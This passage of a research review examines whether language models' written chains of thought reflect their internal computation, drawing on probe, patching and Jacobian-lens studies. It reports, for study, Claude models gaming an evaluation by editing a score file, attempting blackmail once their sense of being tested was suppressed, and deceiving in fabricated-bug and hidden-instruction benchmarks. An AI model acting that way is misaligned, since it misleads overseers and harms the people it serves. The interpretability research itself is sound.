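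Even a perfect measure of how a model uses a step wouldn't show why the model wrote it. A model may read a carried digit from the text because it is there, even though it could have worked the digit out silently. Conversely, suppose that checking finds an error in one solution out of twenty. The other nineteen checks will look unnecessary, but outcome rewards could still have strengthened the habit of checking, and uncertainty about the answer could have prompted each check. Researchers can read hidden states to help determine whether the answer was already settled when the model wrote the check. To find out where the habit came from, researchers have to change the training, for example by training models on irrelevant reasoning.

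## Reading a model's hidden states while it writes

Researchers use probes to tell whether an answer was already settled when a model wrote a check or a doubt. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information, such as the value of an intermediate sum, from the model's hidden states. To train one, researchers run the model on thousands of problems, save its hidden states, and label each one with that information. Training adjusts the probe to match the labels and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe then predicts the value correctly on new problems, the hidden states contain information about it.

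The simplest probe is a linear probe. To predict a digit, it computes ten scores from a hidden state h as Wh + b, where W is a table of learned weights with one row for each digit and b is a list of ten learned constants. It then predicts the digit with the highest score.

A probe can do well even if the model doesn't use the information. If a hidden state contains a 2 and a 3, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to add them itself. Even a value that the model did compute may have no effect on what it writes next, since a probe can use any pattern that correlates with the label, including patterns that the model's later layers ignore. A probe can also fail when the value is present, because the value may be in a form that this type of probe can't read. To find out whether the model uses a value, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output.

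### Sums that appear as the model writes them

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, described two ways in which a model might produce a chain of thought. It might find the answer while reading the problem and then write an explanation for it, or it might work the answer out while writing. The final version of their study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples in the prompt showed the models how to lay out their reasoning:

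A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

All but the smallest model solved nearly every problem in this format. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer, token position and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum in the test problems appeared in the training problems, so a probe was less likely to succeed by memorizing sums such as 2 + 3 = 5. They counted a value as readable once a probe at some layer was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

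Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, no probe identified B correctly more than 50.5 per cent of the time, or A more than 17.9 per cent, although the model could have calculated B as soon as it read "B = 2 + 3" in the problem. Probes could identify B only while the model was writing the equation "B = 5", and A only while it was writing "A = 6". Their accuracy rose just a few tokens before each digit appeared. The pattern was the same in the other eight models and in problems with three calculations. When a value needed no calculation, as in "B = 2", probes could identify it as soon as the model had read it.

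Some problems included an equation that the answer didn't require, such as "C = 4 + 5". In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best probes on the problem text read the irrelevant C with 64 per cent accuracy and the necessary B with 63 per cent. Once the model was writing, accuracy reached 100 per cent for B and never exceeded 33 per cent for C. The model seems to have partly computed both sums while reading, even though it needed only B. The solved examples had taught it to leave C out of the chain, so this result can't show whether a value becomes fully readable because the model needs it or because the model is about to write it.

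Kudo and colleagues next used a method called activation patching to test which hidden states the model uses. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on one problem, saved its hidden states, and inserted them while the model was solving another. They replaced the states for one equation and four layers at a time. For example, A is 6 in "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" and 7 in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4". If the model writes 7 for the first problem after receiving hidden states from the second, those states influence the answer.

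The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the hidden states at "B = 2 + 3" in the chain of thought, where the model had copied the equation. Replacing the hidden states at the same equation in the original problem hardly affected the 5, so the model barely used the value of B there, even though a probe had decoded it about half the time. The later 5, in "A = 1 + 5", depended on "B = 5" and not on the sum before it, so the model probably took the result from the text instead of adding again. The original problem also had a weak influence in most of the other model families.

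The researchers conclude that models compute sub-answers as they write and that these chains of thought reflect the computation faithfully. A comparison of formats in the same paper is more relevant to why a model would write each step. Qwen2.5-7B was right 99.5 per cent of the time when it left out the copied equations and wrote only "B = 5, A = 6", and 77.8 per cent of the time when it wrote only "A = 6". So in the full format, the model used the copied equation without needing it. It also worked out B as it wrote, although it could usually have solved the problem without writing B.

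A model can write a wrong token even when its hidden states contain the correct value. In many of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the probes read the right value shortly before the model wrote a wrong one. In one problem, B was 4 and a probe read 4 at an earlier position, but the model wrote 0.

### Answers that are readable before the text gives them

Hidden states look quite different when a large reasoning model answers general-knowledge questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the model's answer is already settled internally. The study tested DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology,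 chemistry and physics. Both tests offer four options for each question.

They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer, right or wrong, from an unfinished chain of thought:

- An attention probe reads the hidden states of one layer at all positions so far. It learns how much weight to give each position, adds the states up in those proportions and predicts the answer from the total.
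- Forced answering makes the model pick one of the four letters at once.
- A text monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the written reasoning and names the option that the model seems to be heading for, or none if the text gives no sign. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself.

The probe depends on attention. On R1's answers to MMLU questions, attention probes were right 88 per cent of the time on average over all positions, while linear probes on single hidden states were right 32 per cent of the time, where chance is about 28. As a control, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads the answer instead of working it out. The control is weaker evidence than they suggest, because random labels contain nothing from which a probe could learn to solve questions. The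 probe's simplicity is a better reason to trust it, since a weighted sum followed by one linear step can't do much reasoning.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering could often predict R1's final answer from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually together. To quantify this difference, Boppana and colleagues divided each chain of thought into 20 equal parts and measured the slope of each method's accuracy in each part. Their performativity rate is the average difference between the monitor's slope and that of the probe or forced answering.

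| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 is the difference between the slopes of the monitor's and the probe's accuracy, not the share of the text that is performative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a whole chain the monitor's accuracy rises from 40 to 95 per cent and the probe's from 80 to 95. The monitor gains 55 points and the probe 15, so the slopes differ by 0.40 per chain. The measure also misses a constant gap. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would match and the rate would be zero, even though the text always lagged behind the hidden states.

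The rates for GPT-OSS also show that text and hidden states don't always match, even on hard questions. Its rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU, while R1's rate on GPQA-Diamond is close to zero. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where the GPT-OSS probes were right only 51 per cent of the time. However, poor transfer can't explain the whole result, because forced answering gave a similar rate.

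One MMLU question given to R1 asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 had written anything, the probe was more than 90 per cent confident in one option. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. A habit from training texts or from reinforcement learning would explain text like this, but the need account and the version of the uncertainty account that concerns the answer do not.

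Probe confidence can also show how much of its text a model could do without. If R1 had stopped once the probe was 95 per cent confident, and the probe's choice had counted as the answer, it would have kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens. So even on the harder questions, R1 wrote much of its text after the answer was fairly predictable. That later text still had some value, since stopping early would have lost 3 per cent of the accuracy.

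Answers became readable earlier in larger models. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Average probe accuracy rose with size, from 55 per cent for the smallest model to 73 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88 per cent for R1 itself. In the smallest model, the answer became readable mostly in the second half of the reasoning, and the gap between probe and monitor was narrower than in larger models. This suggests that the smaller models needed more written reasoning to answer the same questions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models learned by imitating R1. Probes at many layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also failed to train properly.

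### Doubts in the text and shifts in the hidden states

If reasoning models wrote "wait" purely out of habit, they would write it as often when the answer was settled as when it was open. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step that contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. They then picked out the responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent at every step, which were 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

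| Steps labelled as a change of course, per 100 steps | Confident throughout | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Such steps are therefore about twice as common where the answer is less settled, which supports the uncertainty account. The table doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of internal belief. R1 still changed course in one step out of 50 when the probe was confident throughout, and the less confident group includes every response where the probe started below 90 per cent, even if no large shift followed. A learned habit could explain many of the changes of course made while the probe was confident. Some may also express doubt about something other than the final letter, such as how to rule out another option.

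In some responses, the text and the probe change answers at the same time. On a question about what a print command does in Python 3, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that is right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The probe's answer can therefore change even after its confidence reaches 90 per cent.

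The researchers found no consistent order between shifts in the hidden states and written doubt. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether the model changed course in the following ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond it did not, and GPT-OSS showed a different pattern. The results varied considerably with the window size and the threshold. So it is unclear whether a shift usually prompts the written doubt or writing the doubt causes the shift.

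### How far ahead the hidden states reach

A model might settle on an answer early without having planned the steps that lead to it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from each hidden state in a chain of thought, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. Their method, Tele-Lens, compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers and expands it again. To predict tokens and answers, it then applies the model's own scoring step, as the logit lens does.

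The researchers used twelve tasks and two models: Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The Qwen2.5 model wrote shorter and more regular solutions, so they expected it to show as much planning as one could hope to find.

In the Parity task, the model has to determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the sequence in writing. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to the correct answer right after each of the last digits. Guessing would give 0.50.

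| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

After the second-to-last digit, the model has written the count so far, and the last digit is in the prompt. Combining the two would give the answer, but the probe showed no sign that either model had done so. In another task, which asks whether a chain of links connects two points, the answer became readable from the hidden states only once the model had written the whole path.

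On knowledge questions from a commonsense test and MMLU, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse signal because, on almost every task, the probe was less accurate than the model was when it had to answer immediately. They infer that the signal comes from a rough match between question and option, not from a plan worked out in advance. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the probe reads one hidden state at one layer, while a direct answer draws on every layer and all earlier positions.

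The probe could also predict the text only a short way ahead. For the next two tokens, the actual token was among its top five predictions more than half the time, and accuracy then declined. It declined less on tasks such as Parity, where the solutions follow a fixed pattern. However, this measures only how well the probe predicts exact wording. What the model will say next could already be determined even if the exact words still depend on random sampling.

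Probes could not reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, except, apparently, on Parity and on a task about choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum. In both, the length of the solution depends on the length of the input, which the hidden states can easily reflect. The probes did poorly on the path task, where the length of the solution depends on how far apart the two points are. The good predictions probably relied on the length of the input as a shortcut.

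These results make it unlikely that a model plans all its steps at the start and then writes them down one by one. It seems to select what to write piece by piece, based on the text so far. This is compatible with all five accounts, because each can apply to one piece at a time.

The study also has evidence that, at most points in a chain of thought, the model gives nearly all the probability to a single next token. The researchers used the uncertainty of Qwen3-32B's token choices to predict whether its final answer was right. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. Averaging a standard measure of uncertainty over all the tokens gave 0.72. Using only the 100 most uncertain tokens, in chains that averaged more than 7,000 tokens, gave 0.78. Since most of the text appears where the next token is hardly in doubt, the uncertainty account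 can at best explain the turning points, with the sentences around them following almost automatically.

### Chain length in two models of the same family

The same paper reports how Qwen3 models of two sizes did with and without reasoning. The problems were identical, so these figures allow a fair test of the need account.

| Task | Correct without reasoning, 8B and 32B | Length of reasoning in characters, 8B and 32B |
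|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 28.0% and 49.0% | 2,848 and 1,678 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 70.6% and 78.8% | 4,658 and 2,920 |
| Parity | 49.6% and 46.8% | 10,550 and 6,390 |
| Path between two points | 45.4% and 45.4% | 16,215 and 11,951 |

On the first two tasks, the larger model could do more without writing and wrote about 40 per cent less, as the need account predicts. But it also wrote about 40 per cent less on Parity, where neither model could do better than chance without writing. The larger model may have been able to handle more digits in each step, which its accuracy on whole problems wouldn't reveal. It may also have been more confident in its count and so checked less often. In one Parity solution, Qwen3-32B numbered the digits, counted nine 7s, then listed every digit again and recounted. The specially trained model did the task in about a quarter of the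 text and was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Qwen3-32B, so the problem didn't require the extra length.

Xu and colleagues also used their probe to decide when a model could skip reasoning. If the probe's confidence was high enough after five tokens, they switched the reasoning off and had the model answer directly. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16 per cent of the commonsense questions, 12 per cent of MMLU, 1 per cent of GPQA and none of the Parity problems. Its average accuracy over all twelve tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. For at least those questions, the model would normally have written a chain of thought it didn't need.

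### Early answers and answers computed on the fly

The sums appeared in the hidden states only as the models wrote them, while R1's answers to many MMLU questions were readable before it began writing. The usual explanation for this difference is that the timing depends on the task. An MMLU question often tests a fact that a model can retrieve while reading. A model can't retrieve a count over 40 digits this way, so its hidden states don't contain the answer until it has written most of the count.

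The Tele-Lens study supports this best, because it applied one method to the same models on all twelve tasks and found both patterns. Kudo and colleagues give the same explanation for why their results differ from those of an earlier experiment by Kyle Cox, in which a probe predicted a model's answers before any reasoning. Cox's probe worked on tasks that a model could answer from memory, such as questions about sports, but did poorly on logical deduction.

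Difficulty alone doesn't explain all the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B solved 78 per cent of the two-step sums without writing any intermediate result, so most were easy enough to do silently. But it mostly didn't calculate the answer in advance. Even when the model had to answer directly, the best probe on the problem text recovered the final value only 41 per cent of the time, and probe accuracy reached 81 per cent only once the answer had begun. The important difference may therefore be whether the model is remembering or calculating, rather than how hard the problem is.

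None of these studies compares recall questions with calculations of matched difficulty, so they can't separate the effect of a question's difficulty from the effect of its need for reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is harder than MMLU and also requires more steps of reasoning, so either could explain why R1 behaves differently on the two tests. The arithmetic experiments also used different models, which had at most 34 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. R1 is about twenty times larger than the largest of them.

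The type of probe could account for part of the conflict. Both the arithmetic study and Tele-Lens read one hidden state at a time. On R1, linear probes that did the same failed even on MMLU, where attention probes and forced answering both indicated that the answer was available early. Single-state probes could likewise miss an early sum that is spread over several positions. Running attention probes on a large reasoning model, with calculations of increasing length, would test this. They would almost certainly find no early answer on long Parity problems, since the models can't solve those without writing out a chain of thought, but the result for short sums is an open question.

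### When the test changes the mechanism

Probes don't change the model's computation, so they can't show what information it uses. Activation patching and edits to the text can show this, but they put the model in a situation it wouldn't otherwise be in. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that these interventions can change the dependence researchers want to measure.

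The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 chains of thought that differed only in their numbers. For 111 + 435, the steps were "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers altered one number, for example changing the second step to "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the alteration 39 per cent of the time. At the end of the chain, where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

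Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects the error and shifts its attention elsewhere, whereas the usual interpretation is that it only partly uses these steps. All the chains had the same layout, so the researchers could record the attention weights on 20 other problems and impose them on the altered ones. The next table gives the results for the second addition in the chain.

| Attention weights during the test | Model follows the altered number |
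|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed as in altered problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed as in unaltered problems | 73.3% |

With its ordinary pattern of attention, the model relied on the written number most of the time. The edit had made the number look unimportant. Changes the researchers made in the middle layers usually carried through to the output, while the same change in the earliest layers mostly didn't, perhaps because the model could still adjust.

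When the model was free to continue after an error, it openly corrected the error in 73 per cent of the 60 cases that the researchers read. In 10 per cent, it added a step that made the error harmless. For instance, after a number in 252 + 175 was altered, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which gives the correct total of 427. This step makes sense only as a way to get back to a result that the model could already reach by other means, so a model can write a step to fit an answer as well as to find one.

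This objection applies to several of the results above. When Kudo and colleagues replaced hidden states in the original problem, the copied equation in the chain still contained the old numbers, and the model may have relied on the copy because the two disagreed. The model may therefore use its early partial sums more in undisturbed text than their finding suggests. Forced answering interrupts the model's reasoning, and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's output, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning while the probe's predictions did not. Both problems could also affect the scores for decorative steps.

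The general size of the distortion is unknown. The Brown study used one task for the attention test, and the effect was smaller at most other steps. Imposing attention weights from another problem is also an intervention, so 73 per cent may not be the true rate in ordinary use either.

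## Internal representations that are ready to be put into words

A probe detects whatever its training labels describe, including information the model may have no ready way to express. Testing the access account requires a method that picks out only content already in a form the model can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied it to Claude models made by their own company, Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

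### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose we change one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions, so the top-layer states shift at position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, where each entry is the rate at which one number in a top-layer state changes with one number in the original state. Because top-layer states produce the scores for the next token, the table also shows which words the change makes more likely, next or later in the text.

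Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables on a thousand texts resembling pretraining data. For each layer, they averaged over the texts, the positions t, and the positions t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

E stands for the average. To read a hidden state h, the method multiplies it by J(ℓ) and then applies the network's usual final steps: a normalisation, the table W that scores the vocabulary, and the softmax.

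lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly h disposes the model to output it, on average across contexts. The logit lens is the same calculation without J(ℓ). It works less well in earlier layers, where hidden states represent information differently than they do in the top layer.

In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the averaging the "conceptual heart" of the method. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a representation of a spider makes the model say "8", although in most texts it would make words such as "spider" more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening the representation raises the score of "8" by 3 in this prompt and lowers it by 1 in each of three other texts, while it raises the score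 of "spider" by 1 in all four. The average effect is 0 for "8" and 1 for "spider". Averaging removes the effect specific to this prompt and leaves the word that the representation could generally lead the model to say.

At each layer, every token has a J-lens vector, a direction in the hidden state that favours saying that token. A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any hidden state. The J-space therefore contains only the points reached by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of a hidden state is the point in the J-space nearest to it.

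### Silent steps in the J-space

When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked highly just before the answer. Replacing the "Soccer" vector with an equally strong "Rugby" vector made the model answer "Rugby". The method guarantees some link of this kind, because it finds the vectors by their effect on the output.

In a stricter test, the researchers used representations they had found without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

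The J-space also contains results that the model uses but doesn't write. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 two-hop questions of this kind, swapping the middle term produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's ranking in that order, from earlier to later layers.

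Another test used 90 two-hop questions and representations of the middle term that were again obtained without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of these representations changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the middle term's J-space values fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had also passed through the J-space. The result the model needed for these questions was mostly in a form it could put into words, so the need and access accounts rarely conflict here.

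Small numbers may be an exception. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form that the lens doesn't match. This gap matters because many written reasoning steps consist of small numbers.

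A word in the J-space can also influence the words the model writes before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space and ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended with "morning light".

### What gets into the J-space, and how much fits

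Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out what causes a representation to enter the J-space, but they found that it depends partly on the task. A model must track the number of characters in a line to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens rankings. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and the model answered 46. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at more positions, though the model wrote just "F". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed these answers to 65 and "S", but did not move the line breaks. Results were similar across eleven passages.

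The model uses the line length in all three tasks but has it in a sayable form in only two. Whether information is sayable therefore depends partly on what the model has to do with it. If a problem requires a running total, the model may bring the total into the J-space for that reason. The task's requirement would then be a more basic cause of the model writing the total than the fact that the total was sayable.

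The J-space holds little at once. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens may describe the same thing. An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this view. At each comma, Gurnee and colleagues counted how many of the words read so far ranked in the top 25 in any middle layer. For unrelated words, the count stayed at about six, with only one or two in any single layer. For words from one category, nearly the whole list ranked in the top 25 after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category instead of remembering the items. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals left the top 25 within a few words.

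This limit could be another reason for a model to write down interim results, because new content may displace one that it still needs. The displaced result isn't necessarily lost, though, since attention can retrieve it from an earlier position.

It is less clear whether contents compete for a place in the J-space. In one test, the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the hidden state was close to the state for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign that entry is all-or-nothing, but consider it only partly demonstrated. If contents compete, some selection takes place before the model chooses a token.

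### Reasoning with the J-space suppressed

The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a band of layers. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect reasoning rather than just stop the model from saying certain words. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage barely changed.

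In ordinary text, the model remained fluent, and most of its predictions changed much less than on two-hop questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 then named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Much of a text's wording therefore doesn't depend on silent J-space content. The access account is better at explaining which facts and results a model writes than which phrases it uses to connect them.

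On school word problems, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. This fits the need account. It may not count against the access account, even though the model could still write useful steps, because the researchers did not suppress the tokens that the model was most likely to say next. Those tokens may be the sayable content that a written step requires.

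### Content that the model doesn't write

Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", "orange" ranked first in the J-lens over a range of layers. In the last layers, "edly", the next token of the sentence, replaced it, and the output never mentioned fruit. More generally, the top J-lens token rarely matches the model's next token in the early layers and matches it somewhat more often in the middle ones. The match rate rises sharply in the last few layers, above roughly 92 per cent of the depth. The middle layers therefore contain content that the model could put into words, before the last layers shift to representing mostly the next token.

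Models can also leave sayable content unwritten when they are free to choose their words, which they aren't when copying. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 which of two outcomes it preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started a new answer for it with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. Yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases, and never argued for the one it had preferred. When the researchers instead started the answer with a factual error, "BUT" was much weaker, even though the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

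A stronger objection in the J-space therefore doesn't make the model more likely to write one. The reward account could explain this if training encouraged the model to correct facts but not to voice preferences.

In another experiment, removing content from the J-space also removed it from the written reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 received a blackmail scenario like the one that Macar and colleagues studied, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as it read the prompt. In 71 per cent of 180 runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related tokens, it did so in 3 per cent. Part of this fall may simply be because removing the vectors makes those words harder to produce. But the model's behaviour also changed, as it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

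The 71 per cent also matters for how the model selects what to write. The 180 runs used only six prompts, and every run on the same prompt began with the same hidden states. Unless the model always mentioned the test on some prompts and never on others, it put the same sayable content into writing in some runs and not in others. Random sampling early in the reasoning could produce that difference.

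Some omissions conceal misconduct. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space, although the surrounding text gave no obvious sign of deception.

### Training what a model would say if someone asked

If models reason silently with representations of things they could say, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it about the situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They had Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next.

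To produce the reflections used as training answers, the researchers gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then deleted the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the reflections, not on how to continue the task.

The researchers evaluated the model without asking it to reflect. In one benchmark, the model had to write progress summaries for 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. Another had 100 role-plays, such as a medical consultant with a hidden instruction to mislead users. A second model graded the answers from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication or disclosing the hidden instruction, to 1, for full deception. Training had made some J-lens vectors for words about ethics and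 reflection more active, and the researchers also repeated both tests after removing these vectors, 176 on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

| Benchmark | Model | J-space intact | Ethics and reflection words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role | After reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

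On the first benchmark, removing the words reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. This result is directly relevant to what a model writes, because the lower scores came mainly from summaries that now admitted the fabrication. On the second benchmark, removing the words also made the original model more deceptive, and the difference between the models fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement on that benchmark must have another cause, perhaps J-space content outside the list or changes that the lens doesn't detect.

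The experiment supports a causal link between what a model could say and what it writes. It also shows that training can change what the model could say. The access account is therefore compatible with explanations of where a habit comes from, which in this case was imitation of written reflections.

### Comparing the J-space with the written reasoning

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to detect unfaithful chains of thought, which don't reflect how the model reached its answer. They used questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. For each layer and each fifth of the chain, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses and subtracted the unfaithful average from the faithful one. They then found the five words whose J-lens vectors best matched each difference.

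Their program measures how closely a new chain's hidden states match these words, and how the match changes across layers and as the text progresses. A simple classifier then labels the chain as faithful or unfaithful. Its accuracy on five datasets, giving equal weight to faithful and unfaithful chains, was 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternative methods reached 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would give 0.5.

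On algebra problems, the match in the last layers was about the same for faithful and unfaithful chains over the first 30 per cent of the text. It then levelled off in faithful chains and kept falling in unfaithful ones. The researchers also converted the written words into J-space coordinates and compared them with the hidden states. On questions about common misconceptions, the words and hidden states followed more similar paths in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

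The researchers ran finished chains through Qwen and Llama, but other models had written nearly all of them. (Llama 3.1 8B had written some of the chains in four of the datasets.) The hidden states therefore mostly come from a model reading the text, and may not resemble those of the model that wrote it. So in most cases, the results don't compare what a model could have said with what it did say.

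The readings may also reflect the text of the chain. In one dataset, every chain followed a misleading hint, and a chain counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. The words that best distinguished faithful chains included "text", "provided" and "statement", which could become active just because the model had read a sentence mentioning the hint. The method may be useful for flagging suspicious chains, but it gives little evidence about how a model selects what to write.

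### Changing the text by rotating one hidden state

A single hidden state can determine whether a model writes steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) showed this without the J-lens in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using 25 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model solve a question with a chain of thought and saved the hidden states. Then they gave it the same question with an instruction to answer without showing steps, and replaced the prompt's last hidden state with a saved state, repeating this for every token in the chain. On average, 17 per cent of Llama's saved states and 28 per cent of Qwen's led to the correct answer.

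For each question, they averaged the states that led to the correct answer (c⁺) and the states that did not (c⁻), and combined the averages into a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Finally, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model write. They rotated it only once, before the first token. The table gives some of the results for Llama.

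| Task | Direct prompt, % correct | Chain of thought, % correct | After rotation, % correct | Tokens in chain of thought | Tokens after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58 | 84 | 100 | 138 | 3 |
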